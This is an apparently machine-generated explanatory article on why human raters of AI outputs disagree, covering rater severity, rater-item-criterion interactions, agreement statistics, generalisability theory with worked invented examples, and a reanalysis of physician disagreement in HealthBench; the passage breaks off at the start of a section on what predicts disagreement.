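# Why human raters of AI outputs disagree: interactions between rater, item and criterion, and the limits of rubrics and calibration

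## Raters, items and criteria: what goes into a score

In human evaluation of AI, people judge a model's output. Developers rely on it when a program cannot check the output by itself, such as a summary, health advice or a reply to somebody in distress. They usually ask more than one person, and those people disagree. One rater might give a reply a 6 while another, with the same instructions, gives it a 4.

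Raters disagree partly because some are harsher than others and give lower scores whatever they are rating. The rest of the disagreement depends on the combination of rater, item and criterion, and knowing how strict a rater is in general doesn't help predict it. The two kinds of disagreement have different remedies, so anyone who wants better ratings first needs to know how much there is of each.

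### How people rate AI outputs

A rater, also called an annotator, reviewer, judge or labeller, is a person who scores AI outputs. An item is one AI response to one prompt. A criterion is one quality on which the rater scores an item, such as accuracy or empathy, and the rubric is the document that sets out the criteria and describes what each score means. The system is the AI model that produced the items. Often, individual items matter mainly as a sample for comparing systems.

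Psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests and ratings, calls each question on a test an "item", but the word has taken on different meanings as psychometric methods moved to AI. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses it for a criterion, while the textbook chapter *Reliability* (Stanford AIMS Lab) uses it for a benchmark question. A "rater-by-item" effect in one paper can therefore be a rater-by-criterion effect in another.

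The most familiar format for a rater's judgement is a score on a scale. In the OpenAI summarisation data that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalyse, 15 trained raters scored news summaries from 1 to 7 on content coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Other rubrics break a criterion into checks that an item either meets or fails. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) describes reviewers who watched recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI agent and passed or failed the agent on several checks in each of nine families, including latency and interruption handling. Each family's score was the share of its checks that the agent passed.

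The two formats can also merge. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, put four questions of rising strictness to 46 paid contractors about documents that a search had returned: whether the document was on topic, useful, an answer to the query, and a complete answer. The most demanding "yes" set the grade. (These were search documents rather than AI outputs, though the rating task is much the same.)

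In the last common format, the rater sees two responses and picks the better one. Reward models are usually trained on these choices. A reward model learns to predict which output people will prefer, and its predictions then guide the training of the model that produces the outputs. OpenAI trained its summarisers this way, then used the 1–7 scores to compare the results.

Human ratings are also used to evaluate model raters, which are language models that score outputs in place of people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay scoring, describes agreement with human scores as the dominant test of such models. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compares a model rater's scores with the consensus of three people who scored a student-policy chatbot's answers. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) tests model raters against physicians'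 labels of correct and incorrect. If the humans disagree for reasons nobody has examined, a model rater can be marked down for failing to reproduce the habits of one small panel.

### A small table of scores

Suppose a patient writes to a chatbot about a worrying test result, and the developer collects three candidate replies. Ana, Ben and Chloe score each reply from 1 to 7 on accuracy and on empathy. The scores are invented.

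| Rater | Accuracy, reply 1 | Accuracy, reply 2 | Accuracy, reply 3 | Empathy, reply 1 | Empathy, reply 2 | Empathy, reply 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Chloe | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Ben gives one point less than Ana in every column. This is severity, a rater's tendency to score lower than others on everything (a lenient rater scores higher). Subtracting each rater's own mean removes the disagreement entirely, since both rows become +1, −1, 0, −2, 0, +2.

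Chloe and Ana have the same mean and give the same accuracy scores, but Chloe finds reply 1 warmer than reply 2, and Ana finds the reverse. Subtracting each rater's mean turns Chloe's row into +1, −1, 0, 0, −2, +2, which is as far from Ana's as before. Subtracting each rater's mean on each criterion doesn't help either, because both women average 5 on empathy. They differ because of an interaction, the part of a score that belongs to a particular combination of rater, item and criterion and to none of them alone. Nobody could have predicted it from Chloe's other scores. The table also gives no reason to think that Chloe is the one who is wrong. Perhaps reply 1 is brisk and reply 2 gushes, and many patients would agree with her.

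If the three raters instead choose which of replies 1 and 2 shows more empathy, Ana and Ben both pick reply 2. Ben's harshness doesn't affect his choice, because it lowers both replies by one point. Chloe still disagrees and picks reply 1. When raters choose between two responses, differences in severity like Ben's can't make them disagree. Disagreement can come only from interactions, momentary noise, and habits such as favouring whichever response comes first.

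When raters give scores, the harm a severe rater does depends on who rates what. In a crossed design, where every rater scores every item on every criterion, Ben lowers each reply's average by the same third of a point, so the order of the replies stays the same. If Ben scored only one system's replies and Ana only another's, the first system would lose a whole point just because Ben is stricter. Something similar happened to the interviewing agent when a stricter reviewer joined partway through. Its raw scores stayed flat from March to August 2026, at +0.002 standard deviations a month. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for who had done the reviewing, the trend was +0.102 a month.

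### Where a difference can come from

When raters, items and criteria all vary, scores can differ for seven reasons, or eight if the same rater scores the same item twice. The first three rows below are differences the developer wants to learn about, or at least doesn't mind, rather than disagreement.

| Source | What it looks like | Kind of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Every rater finds reply 3 better than reply 2 | none |
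| Criterion | Every rater gives higher marks for coherence than for coverage | none |
| Item by criterion | A reply is accurate and cold, and every rater sees both | none |
| Rater | Ben marks everything a point lower | level |
| Rater by criterion | One rater is strict about tone and easy-going about accuracy | pattern |
| Rater by item | One rater takes to a reply and marks it up on every criterion | pattern |
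| Rater by item by criterion | One rater finds one particular reply warm that others find cold | pattern |
| Occasion | A rater gives the same reply a 5 on Monday and a 4 on Thursday | occasion |

The names in the last column come from *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. Suppose two judges sentence the same ten offenders. Level noise is the difference between the judges' average sentences. Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's sentences for the same offender, for example when the judge is tired. Pattern noise occurs when the judges would rank the offenders differently, perhaps because the tough judge is lenient on certain offences and the lenient judge is tougher when the victim was vulnerable. *Noise* reports that pattern noise is in many cases the largest of the three and the least obvious. The book is about professional judgement in general, so this may not hold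 for people who score AI outputs.

A prison sentence is a single number, so the division into level noise and pattern noise has no place for criteria, and strictness about one criterion doesn't fit neatly into it. If a rater is hard on empathy, that strictness is level noise when we consider only the empathy scores and pattern noise when we consider the whole rubric.

A rater's strictness also commonly varies by criterion. The stricter reviewer of the AI interviewer scored 1.40 standard deviations below his colleague on latency but only 0.13 below on conversation structure, and the two agreed on whether the video had frozen. He was more lenient than she was on critical failures, a short list of deal-breakers, which he flagged in 2.0% of recordings and she flagged in 5.0%. Zhang and Esposito suggest that reviewers differ in strictness on checks that require a judgement of degree, such as how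 long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on checks that record an event. The explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on one pair of reviewers.

*Unjamming Deferrals* reports a milder case, in which the three raters' average scores differed more on correctness than on groundedness. Their groundedness averages were between 1.62 and 1.64 on a scale from 0 to 2. On correctness, one rater averaged 1.14 and the other two averaged 1.28 and 1.30.

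Correcting for strictness by criterion takes one number per rater per criterion, which is more work than one number per rater but still feasible. Rater-by-item effects are harder to correct because the offset changes with each item. Their best-known form is halo, where a rater's general impression of an item affects scores on criteria that have little to do with it, so that a well-written reply also earns high marks for accuracy. It is impossible to detect such effects in the interview recordings because each recording had only one reviewer, and a low score might come from a bad interview or from the reviewer's dislike of it. Telling the two apart requires several people to score the same item.

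Even in a complete table, the sources overlap more than their names suggest. Chloe differs from Ana only on empathy, but averaged over both criteria, her score is one point higher than Ana's for reply 1 and one point lower for reply 2. An analysis of variance, the standard method for splitting up such differences, would therefore assign half of the discrepancy to the rater-by-item interaction and half to the three-way interaction. The table also can't show whether Chloe would give the same scores next week, because she scored each reply only once.

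### What the agreement statistics report

Most papers on AI evaluation don't divide the disagreement by source. They report one or two summary figures for how well the raters agreed.

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two raters gave the same score. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance agreement. If raters agree on a share *p*<sub>o</sub> of the cases, and would agree on a share *p*<sub>e</sub> if each assigned their usual mix of scores at random, kappa is (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and Fleiss's kappa extends the unweighted version to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated with any number of raters and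 with missing scores, and the analyst can choose how much more heavily to count a disagreement between scores of 1 and 5 than one between 1 and 2.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items. The absolute-agreement version counts differences between the raters' averages as error, while the consistency version leaves them out.

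Here is what these statistics make of the invented raters, with the six scores in each row as the cases.

| Statistic | Ana and Ben | Ana and Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 0% | 67% |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.20 | 0.57 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distances | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | 0.60 |

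A manager who looked at the first two rows would send Ben for retraining. A manager who looked at the last row would send Chloe. (For Ana and Chloe the two intraclass correlations ought to coincide, since their means are equal; the small gap comes from estimating on six scores.)

No single figure shows why raters disagree. An alpha of 0.7 could come from a harsh rater, a rater with her own ideas about empathy, or three raters who were all a bit careless. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both the consistency and absolute-agreement versions of the coefficient and comparing them. A consistency value clearly above the absolute-agreement value points to a systematic difference between raters, such as Ben's. But interactions and occasion noise both keep the consistency value below 1, and the comparison doesn't separate them.

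In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), two measures of agreement gave very different results on the same scores. Four raters judged the creativity of product proposals written by human teams, some with AI help. The raters' averages ranged from 3.05 to 5.36 on a composite built mostly from 1–7 ratings. Krippendorff's alpha for the team scores was 0.03, which taken alone suggests almost no agreement. But the correlations between pairs of raters, which differences in severity don't affect, were between 0.35 and 0.55. Much of the apparent disagreement was therefore severity, which didn't affect the comparison between teams because all four raters scored every submission. Correlations of that size still leave plenty of disagreement about which teams did best, and correcting for severity wouldn't remove it.

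Kappa can also be low when raters rarely disagree. Suppose two raters each flag 5 of 100 replies as unsafe, with 2 replies flagged by both. They agree on 94 of the 100 replies, but kappa is only 0.37. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of model raters, reports percentage agreement alongside kappa and alpha for this reason. Human raters show the same pattern. In the summarisation data, they gave identical scores for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but weighted kappa was only 0.50. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low kappas in those data to raters giving so many 7s.

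*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) provides a more extreme case. Four raters scored AI models' behaviour day by day, and for four of the models alpha on one criterion fell to nominally negative values, even though the raters agreed most on those models. The four models had never left the lowest stage of the scale, so there was almost no real variation for the raters to agree about.

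## How generalisability theory divides the variance

Generalisability theory is a statistical method from psychological and educational testing. It is used to estimate how much each source contributes to the differences between scores, and to predict how reliable the scores would be with more raters. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam developed it for measurements with two sources of error in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (1965). With Nanda, they published the defining account, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, in 1972. Shavelson and Webb's short primer (1991) and Brennan's textbook (2001) keep its framework.

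Older reliability statistics rest on classical test theory, which treats a score as a true score plus a single error term. Cronbach and colleagues replaced the true score with the universe score, which is the average an item would get over every rater and criterion the developer would accept. Shavelson and Webb (1981) explain in *Generalizability Theory* that people who make decisions from scores almost never care about one particular tester on one particular day. A developer uses Ana's scores for a reply to estimate what suitable raters in general would give it.

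The developer has to specify who counts as a suitable rater. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, imagines two investigators of writing skill, one who would accept college instructors with a doctorate in English and one who would accept high-school teachers. Results for one group may not hold for the other, and the same is true of physicians and patients who rate health advice.

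### Seven components

In a crossed design with a single round of scoring, write X<sub>irc</sub> for the score that rater r gives item i on criterion c. The model is

X<sub>irc</sub> = μ + ν<sub>i</sub> + ν<sub>r</sub> + ν<sub>c</sub> + ν<sub>ir</sub> + ν<sub>ic</sub> + ν<sub>rc</sub> + ν<sub>irc</sub>

Here μ is the average of all scores, and ν<sub>i</sub> is the gap between that average and the item's universe score. The rater effect ν<sub>r</sub> is severity (below zero for a harsh rater), and the criterion effect ν<sub>c</sub> is how far scores on a criterion tend to be above or below μ. The interaction ν<sub>ir</sub> is what remains of rater r's average for item i after subtracting μ, ν<sub>i</sub> and ν<sub>r</sub>. The interactions for the other two pairs are defined the same way, and ν<sub>irc</sub> contains everything else.

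The effects are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of a single score:

σ²(X) = σ²<sub>i</sub> + σ²<sub>r</sub> + σ²<sub>c</sub> + σ²<sub>ir</sub> + σ²<sub>ic</sub> + σ²<sub>rc</sub> + σ²<sub>irc</sub>

These seven terms are the variance components. In an invented rating study, items contribute 0.30, raters 0.05, criteria 0.05, item × rater 0.20, item × criterion 0.10, rater × criterion 0.05 and the residual 0.25. The components sum to 1, so each is also a share of the total variance. Raters in this study differ a little in severity (0.05) and a good deal more in which items they favour (0.20).

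### How the scores yield the components

Researchers cannot observe a variance component directly, because it describes all the raters and items that might have been in the study. They usually estimate it from the mean squares in an analysis-of-variance table.

To estimate the item × rater variance, σ²<sub>ir</sub>, the analyst averages each rater's scores for each item over the criteria, subtracts that item's mean and that rater's mean, and adds back the grand mean. The mean square is the sum of the squared results, multiplied by the number of criteria, n<sub>c</sub>, and divided by (n<sub>i</sub> − 1)(n<sub>r</sub> − 1), where n<sub>i</sub> and n<sub>r</sub> are the numbers of items and raters. It would not be zero even with no interaction, because every average contains some residual noise. Its expected value is σ²<sub>irc</sub> + n<sub>c</sub>σ²<sub>ir</sub>, so the analyst estimates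 σ²<sub>ir</sub> by subtracting the residual mean square and dividing by n<sub>c</sub>.

The same method gives the other components. The table applies the formulas in Brennan's module to a study with 50 items, 5 raters and 4 criteria, in which the mean squares equal their expected values.

| Source | Expected mean square | Value | Estimated component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | σ²<sub>irc</sub> + n<sub>c</sub>σ²<sub>ir</sub> + n<sub>r</sub>σ²<sub>ic</sub> + n<sub>r</sub>n<sub>c</sub>σ²<sub>i</sub> | 7.55 | (7.55 − 1.05 − 0.75 + 0.25) / 20 = 0.30 |
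| Rater | σ²<sub>irc</sub> + n<sub>c</sub>σ²<sub>ir</sub> + n<sub>i</sub>σ²<sub>rc</sub> + n<sub>i</sub>n<sub>c</sub>σ²<sub>r</sub> | 13.55 | (13.55 − 1.05 − 2.75 + 0.25) / 200 = 0.05 |
| Criterion | σ²<sub>irc</sub> + n<sub>r</sub>σ²<sub>ic</sub> + n<sub>i</sub>σ²<sub>rc</sub> + n<sub>i</sub>n<sub>r</sub>σ²<sub>c</sub> | 15.75 | (15.75 − 0.75 − 2.75 + 0.25) / 250 = 0.05 |
| Item × rater | σ²<sub>irc</sub> + n<sub>c</sub>σ²<sub>ir</sub> | 1.05 | (1.05 − 0.25) / 4 = 0.20 |
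| Item × criterion | σ²<sub>irc</sub> + n<sub>r</sub>σ²<sub>ic</sub> | 0.75 | (0.75 − 0.25) / 5 = 0.10 |
| Rater × criterion | σ²<sub>irc</sub> + n<sub>i</sub>σ²<sub>rc</sub> | 2.75 | (2.75 − 0.25) / 50 = 0.05 |
| Residual | σ²<sub>irc</sub> | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Raters and criteria have the largest mean squares but some of the smallest variance components. Each rater's mean is based on 200 scores, so even a slight difference in severity shows up in the mean square. Someone who read only the mean squares, or the significance tests based on them, would conclude that severity was the main problem.

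The arithmetic works for complete, balanced data. Analysts need other methods when some ratings are missing or some raters do more than others, as is normal in commercial labelling. *Unbalanced and Missing Data Generalizability Analyses* is a tutorial on these methods. The main alternatives to mean squares are maximum likelihood and Bayesian estimation. According to NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), the approaches usually give very similar results unless some estimates are negative.

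### How far to trust the estimates

Shavelson and Webb call the estimation of variance components the Achilles heel of the theory. They give a formula for the sampling variance of an estimate: twice the sum of the squared mean squares that go into it, each over its degrees of freedom, divided by the square of the constant in the last column of the table. (The formula assumes normally distributed effects.)

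In the invented study, the rater component, which measures differences in severity, is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.048. The item × rater component is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.027. Ten times as many items would lower the standard error of the rater component only to 0.045, because there would still be only five raters to compare. Using twenty raters instead would lower it to 0.022. So if a study with three or four raters finds little difference in severity, that is weak evidence that raters in general differ little, however many items they scored.

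Estimated variance components can also be negative, although a true variance can't be. If the rater mean square in the table had been 3.20, the rater component would have been (3.20 − 1.05 − 2.75 + 0.25) / 200, or about −0.002. Sampling error can produce such a value when the true component is close to zero. Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing the negative estimate with zero and using that zero in any other estimate that depends on it. Shavelson and Webb accept this as reasonable but note that it biases the results, and they find Bayesian estimation attractive because it rules out negative values.

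A negative estimate can also mean that the model is wrong for the data. Suppose the rubric required each rater's scores to average 4. The raters' means would be identical, the rater mean square would be zero, and the estimate would be negative however large the study. Setting the estimate to zero and reporting "no severity" would be a mistake, because the requirement kept any differences in severity from showing in the means.

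### What one score per cell cannot separate

With one score for each combination of rater, item and criterion, the residual mixes the three-way interaction with error. Chloe may reliably find reply 1 warmer than others do, which is an interaction, or she may have misread it once, which is error. Either would shift a single cell of the table, so no calculation on the table can separate them. The Stanford AIMS Lab found the same problem in a simulation of AI models answering benchmark questions. The estimated interaction between model and question was badly inflated with one trial per cell and approached the true value only with repeated trials.

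Repeat ratings separate the three-way interaction from error. Suppose the 0.25 consists of 0.15 stable three-way interaction and 0.10 error. If every rater scores everything twice, the variance between the two scores within a cell estimates the 0.10. The three-way mean square then has an expected value of 0.10 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.40, and subtracting 0.10 and halving the result gives the 0.15.

The second round should come on another day, because a rater who scores a reply twice in five minutes will remember the first score. Another reason is that Ana may be in a hurry when she reaches reply 2 and mark it down on all four criteria. The analysis will then record her hurry as item × rater interaction. Brennan (2000), in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, points out that the occasion of rating is itself a source of variation, which matters whenever judgements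 aren't stable over time. With only one round of rating, some of what looks like personal taste could be occasion noise.

### Two coefficients

The components describe single scores, but developers usually work with averages. For an average over n<sub>r</sub> raters and n<sub>c</sub> criteria, one divides each component by n<sub>r</sub> if its subscript includes r, by n<sub>c</sub> if it includes c, and by both if it includes both. The item component's subscript includes neither, so it is not divided.

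If the aim is to put items in order, the error consists of the terms that can change the order:

σ²(δ) = σ²<sub>ir</sub>/n<sub>r</sub> + σ²<sub>ic</sub>/n<sub>c</sub> + σ²<sub>irc</sub>/(n<sub>r</sub>n<sub>c</sub>)

If the level of the score matters too, for instance because a reply needs an average of 5 before release, the other effects count as well:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²<sub>r</sub>/n<sub>r</sub> + σ²<sub>c</sub>/n<sub>c</sub> + σ²<sub>rc</sub>/(n<sub>r</sub>n<sub>c</sub>)

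The generalisability coefficient (usually written Eρ²) uses relative error, and the dependability index uses absolute error:

Eρ² = σ²<sub>i</sub> / (σ²<sub>i</sub> + σ²(δ))

Φ = σ²<sub>i</sub> / (σ²<sub>i</sub> + σ²(Δ))

If one rater scores each reply on four criteria and the scores are averaged, the relative error is 0.20 + 0.10/4 + 0.25/4 = 0.2875, and the generalisability coefficient is 0.30/0.5875, or 0.51. Absolute error also includes 0.05 for severity, 0.0125 for criteria and 0.0125 for rater × criterion. This brings it to 0.3625 and gives a dependability index of 0.45.

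If the developer could remove severity and rater × criterion effects perfectly, by training or statistical correction, absolute error would fall to 0.30 and the dependability index would rise from 0.45 to 0.50. The generalisability coefficient would stay at 0.51, because neither effect is part of relative error. Adding a second rater instead, without any correction, would raise the dependability index to 0.60.

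Severity does slightly more harm when each item goes to a different rater, because a harsh rater can then lower a reply's rank. The rater and rater × criterion components then count towards relative error, and the generalisability coefficient is 0.46. Correcting perfectly for severity would only bring it back to 0.51.

Both coefficients also depend on how much the items differ. If the developer discarded the weaker replies and the item component fell to 0.10, the generalisability coefficient would drop from 0.51 to 0.26, even if the raters behaved as before. Brennan therefore advises reporting the error variances alongside the coefficients. Here the square root of absolute error is 0.60, so a reply's average is typically about 0.6 points from its universe score, whatever the other replies are like.

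### Which averages help

Working out the coefficients for designs that nobody has yet tried is called a decision study. The table does it for the invented components.

| Raters | Criteria | Scores per item | Generalisability coefficient | Dependability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.60 | 0.55 |
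| 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Three of the designs take 16 scores per item and reach 0.57, 0.70 and 0.77. The single rater does worst because the item × rater component doesn't depend on the criteria. It stays at 0.20 however many criteria are added, so one rater can't exceed 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 even with infinitely many. In general, averaging reduces an error term only when the design samples more of that term's own facet (a source of variation in the measurement procedure, such as raters or criteria). For a given item, averaging therefore reduces item × rater variance only if there are more raters. A better rubric or better training might make the component itself smaller, but experiments would have to test that.

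The Spearman–Brown formula, the traditional way to predict the benefit of a longer test, does not account for this because it treats all error alike. It predicts 0.81 for four times as many scores, however the developer obtains them. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) gives an example from a Californian science assessment. Students did five tasks, and the coefficient with one rater was 0.70. The formula predicts that a second rater would raise this to 0.82, but the coefficient rose only to 0.72. The raters barely differed, while students did well on some tasks and badly on others, so the assessment needed more tasks. The choice between adding raters and adding tasks depends on the variance components.

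Having the same rater score everything again on another day helps less than adding a second rater. If the residual is split as before, and 0.05 of the item × rater component reflects only the rater's mood that day, a second round by the same rater raises the generalisability coefficient from 0.51 to 0.55, while a second rater raises it to 0.66.

A less demanding change is to divide the criteria among raters. Brennan's module shows how to use variance components from a crossed study to predict the results of other designs, including one with different raters for each task. If four raters each score one criterion for every item, instead of one rater scoring all four, each item still gets four scores, but the item × rater variance is divided by four and the generalisability coefficient rises from 0.51 to 0.69. However, four people then have to read every reply, and for long replies the reading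 may be most of the work.

### Fixed criteria and fixed raters

The calculations so far assume that the criteria are a sample from a larger set and that four others would have suited the developer equally well. That assumption is often false. If accuracy, empathy, clarity and safety are exactly the qualities that matter, the criteria are fixed, and the item × criterion variance belongs to the universe score because the developer wants to know each reply's mix of strengths. The universe-score variance becomes 0.30 + 0.10/4 = 0.325, relative error falls to 0.2625, and the coefficient for one rater rises from 0.51 to 0.55, while the item × rater term stays the same.

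Averaging makes little sense when the fixed criteria measure very different things. In that case, the course notes *Generalizability Theory* recommend a separate analysis for each condition of the fixed facet. The item × rater and severity components from such an analysis are not comparable with those from an analysis of the whole rubric. In an analysis of empathy alone, the item × rater component would include the three-way component, so the invented study would show 0.45 instead of 0.20. Severity would include the rater × criterion component and come to 0.10.

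Raters can also be treated as fixed. If the developer wants to know only what Ana thinks, her personal reactions to the items count as signal, so the universe-score variance is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 and the coefficient for the same four scores is 0.85. The scores are an excellent measure of Ana's opinion but a mediocre measure of what suitable raters in general would say. Brennan (2003) shows that correlating one rater's scores on two occasions also treats the rater as fixed. A rater can agree closely with her earlier scores and still disagree with other raters.

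Fixing both facets would eliminate error by definition, which Brennan's module dismisses as nonsensical. Researchers nearly always fix the rubric without saying so. Brennan (2000) notes that most analyses use a single set of scoring rules, so their results can't show whether items would keep the same order under a different set.

### When the object is a system

When the aim is to compare systems, the object of measurement (whatever the scores are meant to tell apart) is the system rather than the item. Differences between items from the same system then count as error, and only differences between the systems' averages count as signal.

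To continue the example, suppose that only 0.05 of the 0.30 for items lies between systems and 0.25 lies between items from the same system. Suppose also that 0.02 of the item × rater variance comes from raters favouring one system throughout, perhaps because they like its chatty style, and 0.18 is specific to single items. The item × criterion variance is likewise split into 0.02 for systems and 0.08 for single items, and the residual stays at the level of items.

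When the object of measurement is a system, one rater using four criteria gives a generalisability coefficient of 0.09 with one item per system and 0.62 with 100. Adding items reduces the item × rater variance because the rater's odd reactions to single replies cancel out. It doesn't reduce the variance from the rater's preferences for particular systems, so a thousand items raise the coefficient only to 0.66, and the limit with one rater is 0.67. Four raters with 100 items each reach 0.79.

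Severity can lower the coefficient far more for systems than it did for items if each system has its own rater, for example if Ben scores only one system's replies and Ana only another's. With 100 items per system, the coefficient then falls from 0.62 to 0.35, and removing severity and rater × criterion effects would bring it back to 0.62.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a decision study of this general type, in which three model raters classified 141 AI responses as safe or unsafe. The aim was to estimate an overall average. Doubling the number of items would have cut the error variance of that average by 38.7%, more than any other single change, while using one model rater instead of three would have raised it by 106%.

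### What the model assumes

The theory assumes that raters are a random sample from the group to which the developer wants to generalise, but it doesn't need normally distributed scores to define the components or coefficients. Brennan (2003) concedes that the sampling assumption is seldom if ever true and defends it as a useful idealisation. It can be hard to justify for AI rating. Five contractors from one agency, all trained by the same person, may resemble each other more than five randomly chosen raters would, and the study will then understate how much raters in general differ.

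Dividing by the number of raters also assumes that their errors are uncorrelated. If four raters discuss a reply before scoring it, their four scores carry less information than four independent ones. The calculation doesn't account for this, so the coefficient will be too high.

Additivity is less restrictive than it sounds, because the interaction terms capture whatever the main effects don't, including differences in how much of the scale raters use. Suppose Ana scores three replies 3, 4 and 5, and a fourth rater, Dan, scores them 2, 4 and 6. Their means are equal and they rank the replies in the same order, but the analysis records an item × rater interaction because Dan uses more of the scale. A large item × rater component therefore doesn't prove that raters prefer different items.

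The calculations also treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 6 to 7. The Stanford AIMS Lab considers this usually defensible for scales with at least five roughly evenly spaced points. The alternative is to assume that the underlying quality is continuous and that each rater has thresholds for moving from one score to the next. A rater who is reluctant to award top marks then has higher thresholds for those marks. Many-facet Rasch models, which are commonly used to correct for rater severity, also assume a continuous scale.

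Pass-or-fail scores and scores near the ceiling distort the division of variance most. Suppose two raters have the same idea of quality, but one has a slightly higher pass mark. Of 100 replies, 90 pass with both raters and 10 pass only with the lenient one. Although the raters differ only in severity, the analysis assigns 9% of the variance to raters, 91% to item × rater and none to items, because the harsh rater's strictness shows only on the ten borderline replies. The same can happen on a 1–7 scale when most items get a 7. When interactions dominate in scores like these, researchers have to check whether the ceiling produced the result.

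For yes-or-no data, each component's share of the variance can depend on the scale of the model. In Messing's safety data, 94% of the classifications were "safe". The interaction between items and model raters accounted for 43.9% of the variance in an ordinary linear analysis, but 87% in a logistic model, which is designed for yes-or-no data and uses log-odds instead of proportions. The components ranked in the same order in both analyses, but Messing warns that the percentages are not intrinsic quantities and that the gains projected from them don't carry over to data with a different share of safe responses.

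## Variance studies of human ratings of AI outputs

Few researchers have split human ratings of AI outputs into variance components, and their estimates of the share due to rater severity differ widely. The estimate is 2.4% of the variance in scores in the largest analysis, and 29% and about 54% in two much smaller ones.

The studies differ in design as well as in results. The large analysis covers a sparse design, in which many raters each gave yes-or-no answers on a small part of the material. The other two cover crossed designs, in which three or four people scored everything, mostly on five- or seven-point scales.

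### Physicians grading health advice

HealthBench is a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025 to test AI models on health questions. It includes 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. For each judgement, a physician read a conversation and a model's response and decided whether the response met one of 34 criteria. A case is a response paired with a criterion. Of the 29,511 cases, 94.1% had exactly two graders. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

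*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) fitted a model with one effect for the physician and one for the criterion, and left all other variation in the residual.

| Component | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

They interpret the physician component as level noise (differences in severity) and the residual as pattern noise (interactions) plus occasion noise (momentary variation). If that were right, pattern and occasion noise together would be 34 times as large as level noise.

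But the model has no effect for the case, so the 81.8% in the residual includes differences in quality that the physicians agree about. Suppose two physicians apply the same criterion to a good response and a bad one, and both pass the good one and fail the bad one. All of the variance goes into the residual even though they agree, because neither the physician nor the criterion predicts which response will pass.

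The published disagreement rate is enough to estimate how much of the residual is disagreement between physicians. A pair of yes-or-no verdicts has a variance of one half if they differ and zero if they match. Two physicians grading the same case differed about 22% of the time, so the average variance within a case is about 0.11, or 61% of the total of 0.181. The table gives the full recalculation, which is approximate and does not appear in the paper.

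| Source | Variance | Share of all variance | Share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 0.029 | 16% | none |
| Case, where physicians agree on the quality | 0.042 | 23% | none |
| Physician severity | 0.004 | 2% | 4% |
| Interactions and momentary noise | 0.106 | 58% | 96% |

Interactions and noise therefore make up a little under three fifths of the variance rather than four fifths. Severity still accounts for only about 4% of the disagreement.

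Physicians could also be strict on some criteria and lenient on others, which this figure for severity leaves out. Borgohain and Mariathas mention that adding a physician × criterion term halved the criterion component and left the residual unchanged. If this split is accurate, strictness by criterion accounts for about 13% of the disagreement. It may not be, because software can also produce an even split when it cannot distinguish two terms, and Borgohain and Mariathas concede that fully crossed effects would have been more appropriate than the specification they used. But even if the entire criterion component were physicians' differing strictness on particular criteria, the two kinds of strictness together would account for about 30% of the disagreement, and the other 70% would still depend on the particular response or on chance.

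The yes-or-no format also hides some severity, as it did for the two raters with slightly different pass marks in the previous section. Suppose that each physician forms a continuous judgement of the response and passes it if it clears a bar. With normal distributions, the same figures then imply that differences in where physicians set the bar are about 12% of the disagreement. That is three times the first estimate, though still a small part. (This calculation isn't in the paper either.)

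No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can say how much of the residual is occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest it could be 20–40%, based on a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypical cells gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. Grading a chatbot's answer is a different task, so the range is little more than a guess.

### What predicts a split between physicians

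If severity explains so little, some property of the cases might explain more. Borgohain and Mariathas tested many such properties and found that most made almost no difference.

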